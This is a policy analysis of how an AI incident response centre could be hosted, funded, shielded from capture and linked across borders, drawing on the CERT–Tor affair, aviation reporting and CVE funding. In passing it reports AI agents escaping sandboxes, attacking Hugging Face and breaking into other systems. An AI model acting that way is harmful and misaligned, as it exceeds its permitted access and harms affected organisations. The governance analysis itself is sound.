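Tor is a free network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. Its users include dissidents, police officers and drug dealers. The nonprofit Tor Project maintains the software, so it acts as the vendor in coordinated disclosure.

Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) reports that on 30 January 2014 someone added 115 relays to the Tor network and began trying to identify people who used its hidden services, websites whose location Tor also conceals. Within about two months, researchers at CERT, the division of the Software Engineering Institute that includes CERT/CC, had proposed a talk on such an attack to the security conference Black Hat. They wrote in their abstract that they had carried out the attack on the live network.

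The Tor Project heard about the research that spring and asked for details, but the researchers declined. In late June they offered a few hints, which helped the Tor Project find the attacking relays and remove them on 4 July, 155 days after they appeared. If an outsider had reported the same flaw to CERT/CC on the day the relays appeared, CERT/CC would normally have published it around 16 March under its policy.

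Black Hat cancelled the talk on 21 July, saying that the university and the institute had not approved the material for release. The Tor Project said in *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (2014) that it had not asked for the cancellation and was still working with CERT on a coordinated disclosure. But the researchers stopped answering, and on 30 July Dingledine (2014) wrote for the project in *Cancelled black hat talk* that he had "timed out on them" and released the fix without their help.

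Ed Felten, who wrote the Princeton article, pointed out that CERT's purpose had been to prevent attacks, report flaws to vendors and eventually inform the public. Its staff now appeared to have carried out an attack and withheld the flaw from both vendors and the public. *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) described CERT's silence as particularly strange because the organisation coordinates notices about flaws worldwide.

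The dispute grew in November 2015, when the Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* (2015) alleged that the FBI had paid the researchers to attack users in a broad sweep and then search the data for people to accuse of crimes. The project said it had "been told" that the payment was at least $1 million, but published no proof. The FBI called the reports inaccurate.

Carnegie Mellon University replied in its *Media Statement* (2015) that it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research, obeyed the lawful ones and "receives no funding for its compliance". Motherboard noted that the statement did not mention Tor and that the university declined to answer further questions. The wording also left open whether anyone had paid for the research itself.

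The best evidence came from a criminal case, *United States v. Farrell*. The government had charged Brian Farrell with a drug conspiracy for allegedly helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a marketplace on Tor. He asked the court to make prosecutors disclose more about the institute's part in identifying him. The *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2016) denied his request, but it confirmed that the Defense Department had funded the research in which the institute found Farrell's internet address, and that the police had then obtained the address with a subpoena. The judge held that Farrell could not reasonably expect the address to stay private, because Tor users have to reveal it to strangers who run relays.

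The order mentions contracts involving the institute, the Justice Department and the Defense Department, and meetings between Justice Department officials and the institute, none of which the university had disclosed in its three-paragraph statement. The order does not establish that the FBI paid for the attack.

Schneier (2015), in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, concluded that CERT/CC had lost its credibility "as an honest broker". He also wrote that CERT never told the Tor Project about the flaw, but a month later he corrected this to say that it had. So CERT/CC's coordinators may have been doing their ordinary job while colleagues in the same division were exploiting the flaw. Outsiders could not tell, because both groups worked under the CERT name and the university would not explain.

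The judge saw no violation of Farrell's constitutional rights, so the breach was one of trust. People reported flaws to the institution so that vendors could fix them, but it had used a flaw for a sponsor's research and collected data about users that the police could then demand.

An AI response centre could end up in a similar position. Its analysts would know of jailbreaks that an intelligence agency might want to use, and would hold transcripts that include conversations from a developer's customers. The centre should forbid any use of a reported weakness except to test and contain it, and leave offensive research to other organisations. It should also delete data early, because only a law, not a promise of confidentiality, can protect the data it keeps from a subpoena.

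### When the state gets the flaw first

China now requires companies to report flaws by law instead of relying on trust. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

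In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that much of the internet used. The engineer followed ordinary coordinated disclosure and told the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

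Vendors can seldom write and distribute a patch in 48 hours, so the Chinese state learns about many flaws while they can still be exploited. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts cyber espionage. A short reporting deadline is safe for a product's users only if the recipient has no interest in exploiting the flaw.

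The American practices of October 2026 raise a milder version of this problem. They are voluntary, but one of the three agencies that receive the reports is the NSA, which protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A report on how an agent escaped from a sealed network could help with both. A centre that wants foreign victims to report incidents should be able to promise that their reports will not go to the NSA's offensive side.

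### Legal shields that expire

American law protects some reports from being used against the company that made them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange threat information with each other and the government. It limits their liability for sharing, exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege, as Inside Privacy (2026) explains. Hunton (2026) adds that the protections also cover regulators' use of the information. The Act also authorises defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA (2026).

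Congress gave these provisions a life of ten years and has since renewed them for a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended without a renewal | – |
| 12 November 2025 | First extension | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | Second extension, backdated to the original expiry | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Third extension | 11 December 2026 |

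After the first extension, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and reconsider how they shared information. In mid-November 2026 the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security firm Finite State, called short renewals counterproductive (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*).

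The damage from the lapse of 2025 may have been small. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, the information sharing centre for hospitals and other health organisations, is quoted by Paubox as saying the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among his members. Weiss wants the Act to become permanent, so he had no reason to play down the effect. But his members had been exchanging information for years and could expect Congress to renew it eventually. A developer making its first report to a new centre would have no such habit of sharing.

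The Act also covers only part of what an AI centre needs, because it protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A description of how agents got out of a sandbox probably qualifies, because it explains how to defeat a security control. The Act probably doesn't cover evidence that training had made a model more deceptive, or a finding that a model gives unusually good advice about pathogens, so those reports would need a separate safe harbour.

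Companies lost another protection in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the council in which it discussed threats with infrastructure operators. Its successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), opened in the summer of 2026 for an initial two years. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries outside the traditional sectors, which might suit AI developers.

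The old council protected participants from liability so executives could discuss incidents as a group without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. The document establishing ANCHOR-CI omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* (2026). The omission matters more for planning than for an emergency call to a duty officer. To prepare a joint stop, for example, rival developers would have to agree on when they would all withdraw their products, and their lawyers would want antitrust protection before they met.

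### Should the body that hears confessions give orders?

The White House task force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and response and another for law enforcement, both under the same chair. EconoTimes describes no barrier between them. A response centre needs a clearer answer to the question of whether the people who receive reports should also be able to restrict or punish the company that makes them. The argument for separation has four premises:

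1. The centre will learn about many incidents only if the developer reports them.
2. Developers tell less to a body that can act against them.
3. A body with powers cannot credibly promise to ignore what it hears.
4. The lost reports would do more harm than the delay that separation causes.

If all four are true, the centre should receive reports and leave orders to someone else.

The first premise is well supported for incidents that begin inside a company, such as the Medicare breach, which might never have become known without OpenAI's email. It is weaker when others can see the damage, although they often discover it late. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, and independent researchers discovered some of the year's other cases, CNA reports.

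Aviation provides the best-known evidence for the second premise. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. The system works like this:

- A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries the sender's name.
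- NASA's analysts may phone the sender with questions. They then return the strip and remove identifying details from the report.
- NASA warns the FAA and the industry about hazards that it finds in the reports.
- The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days.

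The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. But AI companies face different incentives from pilots. Filing a report helps protect a pilot's own licence, whereas a company has to weigh reporting against a product launch and its share price.

A legal duty to report can make up for some of this reluctance, but only if the company expects to be found out. Ignoring other motives, a company reports when

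R < d × S

where R is what reporting costs it, d is the chance that the incident will come out anyway, and S is the penalty for having hidden it. Suppose d is 10%. New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would then outweigh a reporting cost of up to $100,000, and a delayed model could easily cost a hundred times as much. The state could raise the penalty, or raise the chance of discovery by placing evaluators inside companies. It could also reduce R by promising that no one will use the report against the company. Separation helps with R, so it is useful even when reporting is compulsory.

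The third premise needs correcting, because the Software Engineering Institute had no power to punish anyone, yet its data still reached a prosecutor. Splitting the work between two offices achieves little if one can subpoena the other. The promise becomes credible when a statute bars officials from using a report as evidence, and such a statute could also bind a regulator. Separate offices still help, because an official who has read a confession cannot easily forget it when deciding where to investigate next.

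The fourth premise fails when harm is ongoing. The agents spent about two days attacking Hugging Face. An official who had to begin a separate inquiry before ordering a stop would probably have been too late. Ordering a stop without good information is also dangerous, as the government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June suggests.

NASA keeps aviation incident reports confidential, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which it passes to the authorities with the names attached. An AI centre could make a similar exception at its highest severity level. When serious harm is continuing or imminent, the duty officer would have to tell a separate official which model is involved, what it is doing and what would stop it. That official could use these facts to issue a short restriction order but not to impose a fine. The centre would not share other reports, except through the warnings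 it sends to victims and other developers.

This arrangement gives developers a reason to understate an incident so that it stays below the threshold. The centre's own analysts should therefore set the incident's level, and a company that lies in its report should lose the protection. That protection should cover only the report, so Services Australia, for instance, could still use its own logs to sue over a break-in, and the police could still use them to investigate it.

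Developers have less reason to ignore a centre with no authority if they know it may refer the case to someone who can issue an order. If the rules had announced this beforehand, a referral would also look less like a broken promise than an order from the centre that took the report would.

### Too few developers to hide among

The usual objection to copying aviation is that rivals could often guess which developer had sent an anonymous report. Suppose there are six frontier developers. A rival can rule itself out, so it has a one in five chance of guessing the sender. If only two of the other five run the kind of hacking test described in the report, the chance rises to one in two, and one more detail may identify the sender.

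The objection is right about anonymity but overlooks how the protection in aviation works. A pilot who asks the FAA to waive a penalty shows it the strip NASA returned. By then the FAA knows who the pilot is and what happened. The waiver does not depend on secrecy, so a law could give the same protection to a developer that everyone can identify. The developer would keep a dated receipt from the centre and produce it if a regulator later brought a case about the same incident.

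A receipt would not spare the company embarrassment among its rivals. The embarrassment may matter less than it once did, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged break-ins by their models in 2026. The centre could also forbid developers that receive a warning to publicise it or use it in their marketing, and exclude those that break this rule.

Anonymity may work better for employees, because the large developers have thousands of them. But if only four people were on call when someone dismissed an alert, their manager can guess who reported it. An employee in that position needs protection against being fired, and before taking a statement, the centre should explain that it may not be able to hide who gave it.

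Each breach of trust does more damage when there are few developers. When NGSS stopped reporting, CERT/CC still heard from many other researchers, and Litchfield could publish the flaws he found through other channels. If one of six frontier developers stopped cooperating, the centre would no longer learn about that company's internal tests, and hardly anyone outside the company could supply the same information. So even a centre that relies mainly on trust needs to be backed by a legal duty to report.

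## Host institution, funding and capture

A law can protect what developers report, but an institution has to hold the reports and someone has to fund it. An institution is captured when it serves its funder, its host or the firms it deals with instead of the public. The risk of capture is greatest when one official or company can dismiss the centre's head, cut off its funding and read its files.

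### Five possible hosts

CERT/CC belongs to a federally funded research centre, which a university or non-profit runs for a government sponsor. A response centre could also belong to a cyber agency, an AI safety or security institute, an industry body or an independent non-profit. The table uses American examples where they exist.

| Host | Who can dismiss its head | Who can cut its money | Who can read its files | What it gains |
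|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centre (Software Engineering Institute) | Carnegie Mellon University | The Defense Department, its sponsor | The sponsor; courts | Researchers, some distance from regulators |
| Cyber agency (CISA) | The President | Congress and the White House | Its parent department; Congress; courts | Contacts at power, water and other utilities; a night desk |
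| AI institute (CAISI) | The Commerce Department or the White House | Congress and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department; Congress; courts | Testing agreements with developers |
| Industry body | A board chosen by its members | The members | Members, unless its rules forbid it; courts | Developers' money and engineers |
| Independent non-profit | Its own board | Its donors or clients | Its own staff; courts | Distance from both government and developers |

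The research centre is less independent than it looks. US procurement rules require such centres to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsor, and the Tor affair showed that a sponsor's interests can conflict badly with those of the people who send in reports.

A cyber agency could warn a water company fastest, because it probably knows whom to call. But companies may not trust it with their secrets. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* quotes the news site Votebeat, which found that three election technology companies had begun sharing less with CISA. Some feared that a more politicised agency would expose their weaknesses or use that information against them. None would speak publicly, so it is hard to know how common this is.

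CAISI has the best access to models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. A developer that reported an incident to CAISI would be giving information to the department that could take its model off the market. The White House has also shown that it can remove a CAISI director within days.

An independent non-profit, by contrast, can keep its distance from everyone but has no right of access. METR, for example, could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in. A law could give the non-profit that right, which is easier than making a government department independent of the government. A non-profit with powers set out in law therefore looks like the best permanent host. It could borrow testers from an AI institute and use a cyber agency's contacts, though each borrowed service would add another organisation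 to call in an emergency. Since such a body would take years to set up, an existing institute could run the intake desk first and hand over the files later.

### What dependence on one funder has done

The CVE catalogue of software flaws came within about a day of losing its funding in April 2025. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it for the US government, disclosed that its contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the contract was worth $57.8 million and ran out on 16 April, but included an option to continue until 16 March 2026. CISA used the option at the last minute, though it could presumably have done so weeks earlier and avoided the alarm.

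The scare had lasting effects. Members of the CVE board announced a foundation to make the catalogue less dependent on a single government, eSecurity Planet reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own identification system. VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the CVE system faltered.

CISA and MITRE have since agreed a new contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the catalogue used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now appears to have its own protected line. The article's sources are unnamed except for Pete Allor, a board member who helped set up the new foundation. Minutes published by the CVE Board (2026) partly support the report, recording an assurance in January that there was "no funding cliff in March". They also record that a board member again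 asked to see the contract and still could not. Outsiders therefore cannot check how long the money is guaranteed or what could end it.

Congress has considered a firmer guarantee. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role into law. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that officials worried rigid rules would stop the programme from adapting. A law for a response centre could avoid this problem by setting the centre's funding and letting it choose its own procedures.

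The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns American states, cities, schools and hospitals about cyberattacks, lost its federal funding in 2025. Federal subsidies had let it provide this service free of charge for 21 years. On 6 March the government cancelled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and incident response, according to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) puts the cut at $10 million. The non-profit then spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. The remaining federal support ended on 30 September, and the MS-ISAC moved to paid membership.

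CISA called 30 September the "planned end" of the agreement and said it would help states and cities directly with grants, free tools and regional advisers. This may accurately describe why the agreement ended in September, but it does not explain the cuts in March.

Eight months after the funding ended, membership had fallen by about 70%, from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington State had to leave because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their shared view of current threats. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 received free or discounted membership.

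In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security says that the quality of its work has not suffered and that automation made up for the staff it lost. It has an interest in saying so, but it still collects data from roughly 400,000 devices. The cuts have probably done more damage to the distribution of warnings than to their quality. Non-members can read security advisories on the website, typically within 72 hours of members getting them by email, and can read some analysis about two weeks late. A warning that late would be of little use in an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face.

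CISA has also suffered from depending on one funder. A letter from House Democrats to GAO, released by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), cites press reports that CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, by mid-2025. Its then acting director told a House committee in early 2026 that "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In March his successor announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts and, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), up to $707 million in funding. The letter's signatories acknowledge that little is known about how the losses have affected CISA's services, and they want GAO to find out.

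One anonymous source told Axios that President Trump associates CISA with its former director's claims about the security of the 2020 election. This is weak evidence of a motive, but a response centre inside a large agency could still lose staff because of a quarrel over work unrelated to AI.

### The standards body planned by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed to fund an AI standards body themselves. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

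The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules. The plan does not appear to include responding to incidents, but a body that sets reporting standards would be an obvious candidate to receive the reports.

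Hassabis argued that industry should provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract world-class specialists and pay for large-scale computing (CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). METR and Redwood's heavy use of computing at OpenAI suggests that the costs are high. A voluntary body set up without the government may also be better than none. According to Stan's summary of The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

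Some critics say companies will be too lenient with themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Others say the companies will put too much of a burden on everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but a testing standard that costs $20 million to meet would be much harder for a small developer to afford than for Google.

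The model the companies chose strengthens the first charge. They want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers and gets most of its money from them. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a comparable agency behind it, the new authority could lose any member that disliked a decision, along with that member's money.

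This would be a serious defect in a response centre. The centre may have to warn the public about a member's model or recommend withdrawing it, and the other members would profit if it did. Hassabis's argument is a good reason to make developers pay for a centre, but it doesn't follow that they should run it.

### Ways to pay

| Instrument | Who can stop the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual contract | The agency, by not renewing | The centre has to please the agency every year |
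| Multi-year appropriation | The legislature, by passing a new law | The workload may outgrow the sum |
| Levy on developers | The legislature, by repealing the levy | Developers lobby together for a lower rate |
| Membership fees | Each member, by leaving | Those who most need help may not be able to pay |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the centre has the money | Very expensive to set up |

Workloads can grow quickly. Submissions to the CVE catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). A five-year appropriation based on the 2020 figure would have been far too small by the end. An endowment has the same problem and requires much more money upfront. A centre that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $1 billion to spend $40 million annually.

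If a centre relies on membership fees, each departure can raise the fees for those who remain and lead more of them to leave. The Center for Internet Security has warned its members that fees would rise if federal funding fell further. Fees also suit emergency work poorly, because a centre must be able to warn victims who have never heard of it.

A hypothetical example shows how differently funding from one main funder and funding from a levy can fail. Two centres each spend $40 million a year and hold $20 million in reserve, enough for six months. The first gets 80% of its income from one government agency. The second is funded by a levy on five developers, scaled to their size: $16 million, $10 million, $8 million, $4 million and $2 million. Each centre then loses its largest contributor.

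| | One main funder | Levy on five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income lost | $32 million | $16 million |
| Annual income left | $8 million | $24 million |
| Reserves last, at full spending | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| To restore the budget | Find a new funder for $32 million | The other four pay two thirds more |

The first centre's $20 million reserve would cover its $32 million annual shortfall for seven and a half months. That is slightly longer than the MS-ISAC had between the cuts of March 2025 and the end of its federal funding, and the MS-ISAC lost most of its members. If the centre halved its spending immediately, it would draw $12 million a year from the reserve, which would then last 20 months. After that, it would have $8 million a year. Staffing three technical roles around the clock would take $5.4 million of that, leaving little for computing or managers.

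The levy looks much safer because a developer that is annoyed with the centre can't stop paying unless it goes out of business, leaves the country or wins in court. But all five payments depend on the same law, and the developers could end them together by persuading the legislature to repeal it. The second centre would then lose all $40 million at once, and its reserves would last only six months, less than the first centre's.

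Funding the centre through both a levy and a government grant would be safer than relying on either. The levy could cover most of the budget, and a smaller multi-year grant could keep the intake desk open if the levy failed. Twelve months of reserves would give a legislature time to act. The centre also needs a closing plan, because a bankrupt centre would still hold transcripts, unpublished jailbreaks and open cases. The plan should name the body that would take over the cases and list what the centre would delete.

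### Three routes to capture

Funding is the most obvious route to capture. Suppose the centre is about to warn hospitals about a model made by the developer that pays 40% of its budget. Even without a threat, the centre's managers would understand what losing that payment would mean. The usual remedy is to make payment compulsory, fix the rate for several years and have the tax authority collect it. Capping any one company's share would also help, although it would shift some of the cost to smaller developers. The centre should publish its funding agreements, unlike CISA and MITRE.

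Companies can still bargain when payment is compulsory. American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration under a law that Congress must renew every five years, and the agency negotiates performance targets with the industry before each renewal. AI developers could seek similar talks about how quickly a centre closes its cases, though a levy without an expiry date would give them fewer opportunities to do so.

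Staff who hope to work for the developers they investigate can also be a route to capture. An analyst who expects to apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to be gentle with Anthropic now. Limits on secondments cover only people who arrive from developers, so the centre also needs a waiting period before staff can join a developer, and a duty to disclose job talks and withdraw from that company's cases.

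A waiting period makes hiring harder unless the centre pays for it. If the centre had 23 responders who each stayed two years, about 11 or 12 would leave each year. Paying everyone who left CAISI's technical salary of $195,200 for a year before they joined a developer would cost about $2.2 million, less than 6% of a $40 million budget. Most would probably not go to developers, so the true cost would be lower. Six months might be enough to deter the worst conflicts of interest without putting off good applicants, since a year is a long time in AI research.

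The third route to capture is the centre's dependence on firms for access, which neither a levy nor a waiting period removes. A centre that will need a developer's logs later may soften its report now, much as METR and Redwood worried about future invitations when they wrote theirs. A legal right of access removes the need for an invitation but doesn't make engineers answer questions quickly, so the centre should publish how long each developer takes to provide what it asks for.

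All these remedies depend on someone who can enforce them inside the centre. The CVE board is a poor model for this because it mainly gives advice and MITRE makes the final decisions. A response centre's board should be able to read every funding contract and should have to approve the dismissal of the centre's head. Board members will have conflicts of interest too. In January 2026 the CVE board discussed a complaint that raised this problem, and favoured leaving such cases to a small group of members with no stake in the outcome. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a response centre would have to find most of those members outside the industry.

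## Incidents that cross borders

A national centre has legal authority only in its own country. Suppose an American developer runs an agent on rented servers in Germany, and the agent gets into a hospital network in Ghana. A Ghanaian centre could visit the hospital, but most of the evidence and the means of stopping the agent would be abroad.

| Who | What the centre would ask for | If they refuse |
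|---|---|---|
| The hospital and Ghanaian network companies | Logs, blocked connections | Use Ghanaian law |
| The German cloud company | A copy of the rented machine, then its suspension | Ask Germany's cyber agency or police |
| The American developer | A stop to the run, a list of stolen passwords, transcripts | Ask an American centre, or threaten the developer's business in Ghana |

The police have the fastest formal route. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including these three, keep a contact on duty at all hours. One country's police can ask another's to have data preserved for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting country time to prepare a slower legal request for the data itself. But the treaty deals with crimes, and breaking into a computer is usually a crime only if someone intended it. Preserving evidence also doesn't stop the agent, so the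 centre needs someone abroad who is willing to help with that.

### What FIRST solved

Computer emergency teams had the same problem soon after CERT/CC opened. Other organisations set up teams, and in October 1989 a second worm exposed how badly the teams coordinated. The following year the teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members in governments, companies and universities. FIRST cannot give orders, and its members still handle their own incidents, but it makes it easier for them to help one another.

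Response teams use a directory of named contacts and encrypted messages to communicate across borders. Existing members vouch for a new team before it joins the directory, so even an unfamiliar team has been checked by someone. Each team publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that team can read. The sender also signs the message so the recipient can verify who wrote it.

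The third is a set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol, that tells recipients how far they may pass information on:

| Label | Who else may see it |
|---|---|
| Red | Nobody |
| Amber+Strict | Colleagues who need to know |
| Amber | Colleagues and clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

With small changes, all three would be useful for AI incidents. The directory should list the person at each developer who can halt a run, because a foreign contact who can only read the message is of limited use. The labels cover who may read a message but not which software may process it, so the sender should also state whether recipients may give the message to an AI model.

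The labels are promises, and a national law can override them. China's 48-hour reporting rule, for instance, would still apply to a Chinese company that received details of a flaw in its own product. Political disputes can also cut teams off, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The network of AI institutes

The nearest equivalent for AI is a network of safety and security institutes that began work in 2024. Its ten founding members included Australia, the EU, the UK and the US, but not China. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly well. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the members have tested AI agents together and published points of agreement on automated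 evaluations.

Those are agreements about how to test models. The members do not appear to have promised to warn one another about incidents or to keep anyone on call. Even Australia's institute did not hear about OpenAI's Medicare email for nine days. The network would be more useful a day or two into an incident, when a victim's government needs specialists who can say what the model can do.

### The US–China channel

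On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The White House document gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted. It also did not name the agencies that would run the channel, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government.

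Bessent returned to the subject in New York on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release. He said they were still establishing the channel. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also called the channel a proposal in development.

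The hardest choice is which incidents should prompt a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's would catch incidents earlier, but it could produce many calls, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify.

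The two tests could apply at different levels. Technical staff could exchange notices of every confirmed intrusion, while senior officials would call each other only about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes that the countries' leaders hear quickly about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

Triolo adds that both governments first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The US still has no such federal rule, so the American official on duty may have nothing to pass on.

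### China's four phases

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025) explains how the country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied those phases to generative AI services in guidelines that also define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

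| Phase | What the guidelines ask of AI providers | What Zhang and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Danger thresholds with safeguards planned for each; direct lines between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; cloud companies look for models copying themselves |
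| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspend public and internal access to the model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review the response | Investigations that assign no blame; regular exercises |

The paper's main proposal concerns the first two phases. Each developer would write a frontier safety policy setting out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Chinese providers already have to pass a security assessment and then register any public-facing model that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers 31 risks, mostly related to content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues propose that registration also require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks.

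This would give Chinese regulators leverage, because a developer that refused could not release its model. Voluntary promises to publish such policies have a poor record. Twenty companies made that promise in Seoul in 2024, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not kept it when METR reviewed the promises in December 2025. But a condition on public release would not cover unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The authors also concede that such policies do little for response and recovery.

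China's response phase had a mild test in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or essential data. Regulators then restricted its use in state firms and government agencies. CNCERT has been a member of FIRST since 2002, so it would be an obvious first contact for a foreign centre. But the paper's proposals focus on protecting China and include little about warning anyone else.

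### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has tried to measure such arrangements in 24 countries, including Australia, China, the UK and the US. Its researchers, mostly from Chinese institutions, answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public documents available by the end of August 2026. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) to D. They count an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

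| Indicator | Countries with S or A | Minimum for an A |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 | UN or similar work, standards work and one further activity |
| Emergency response and review | About 10 | A plan covering AI, practical experience, and coordination or follow-up |
| Warning other countries and joint exercises | 7 | A multinational exercise on AI, plus a sharing agreement or joint notice |
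| Incident and near-miss reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty and a published case |

Twice as many countries take part in international AI bodies as have stable arrangements for warning one another. Membership of FIRST or a similar regional body earns only a C on the cross-border indicator. That seems right, because membership doesn't show that anyone has used the body's contacts for AI incidents.

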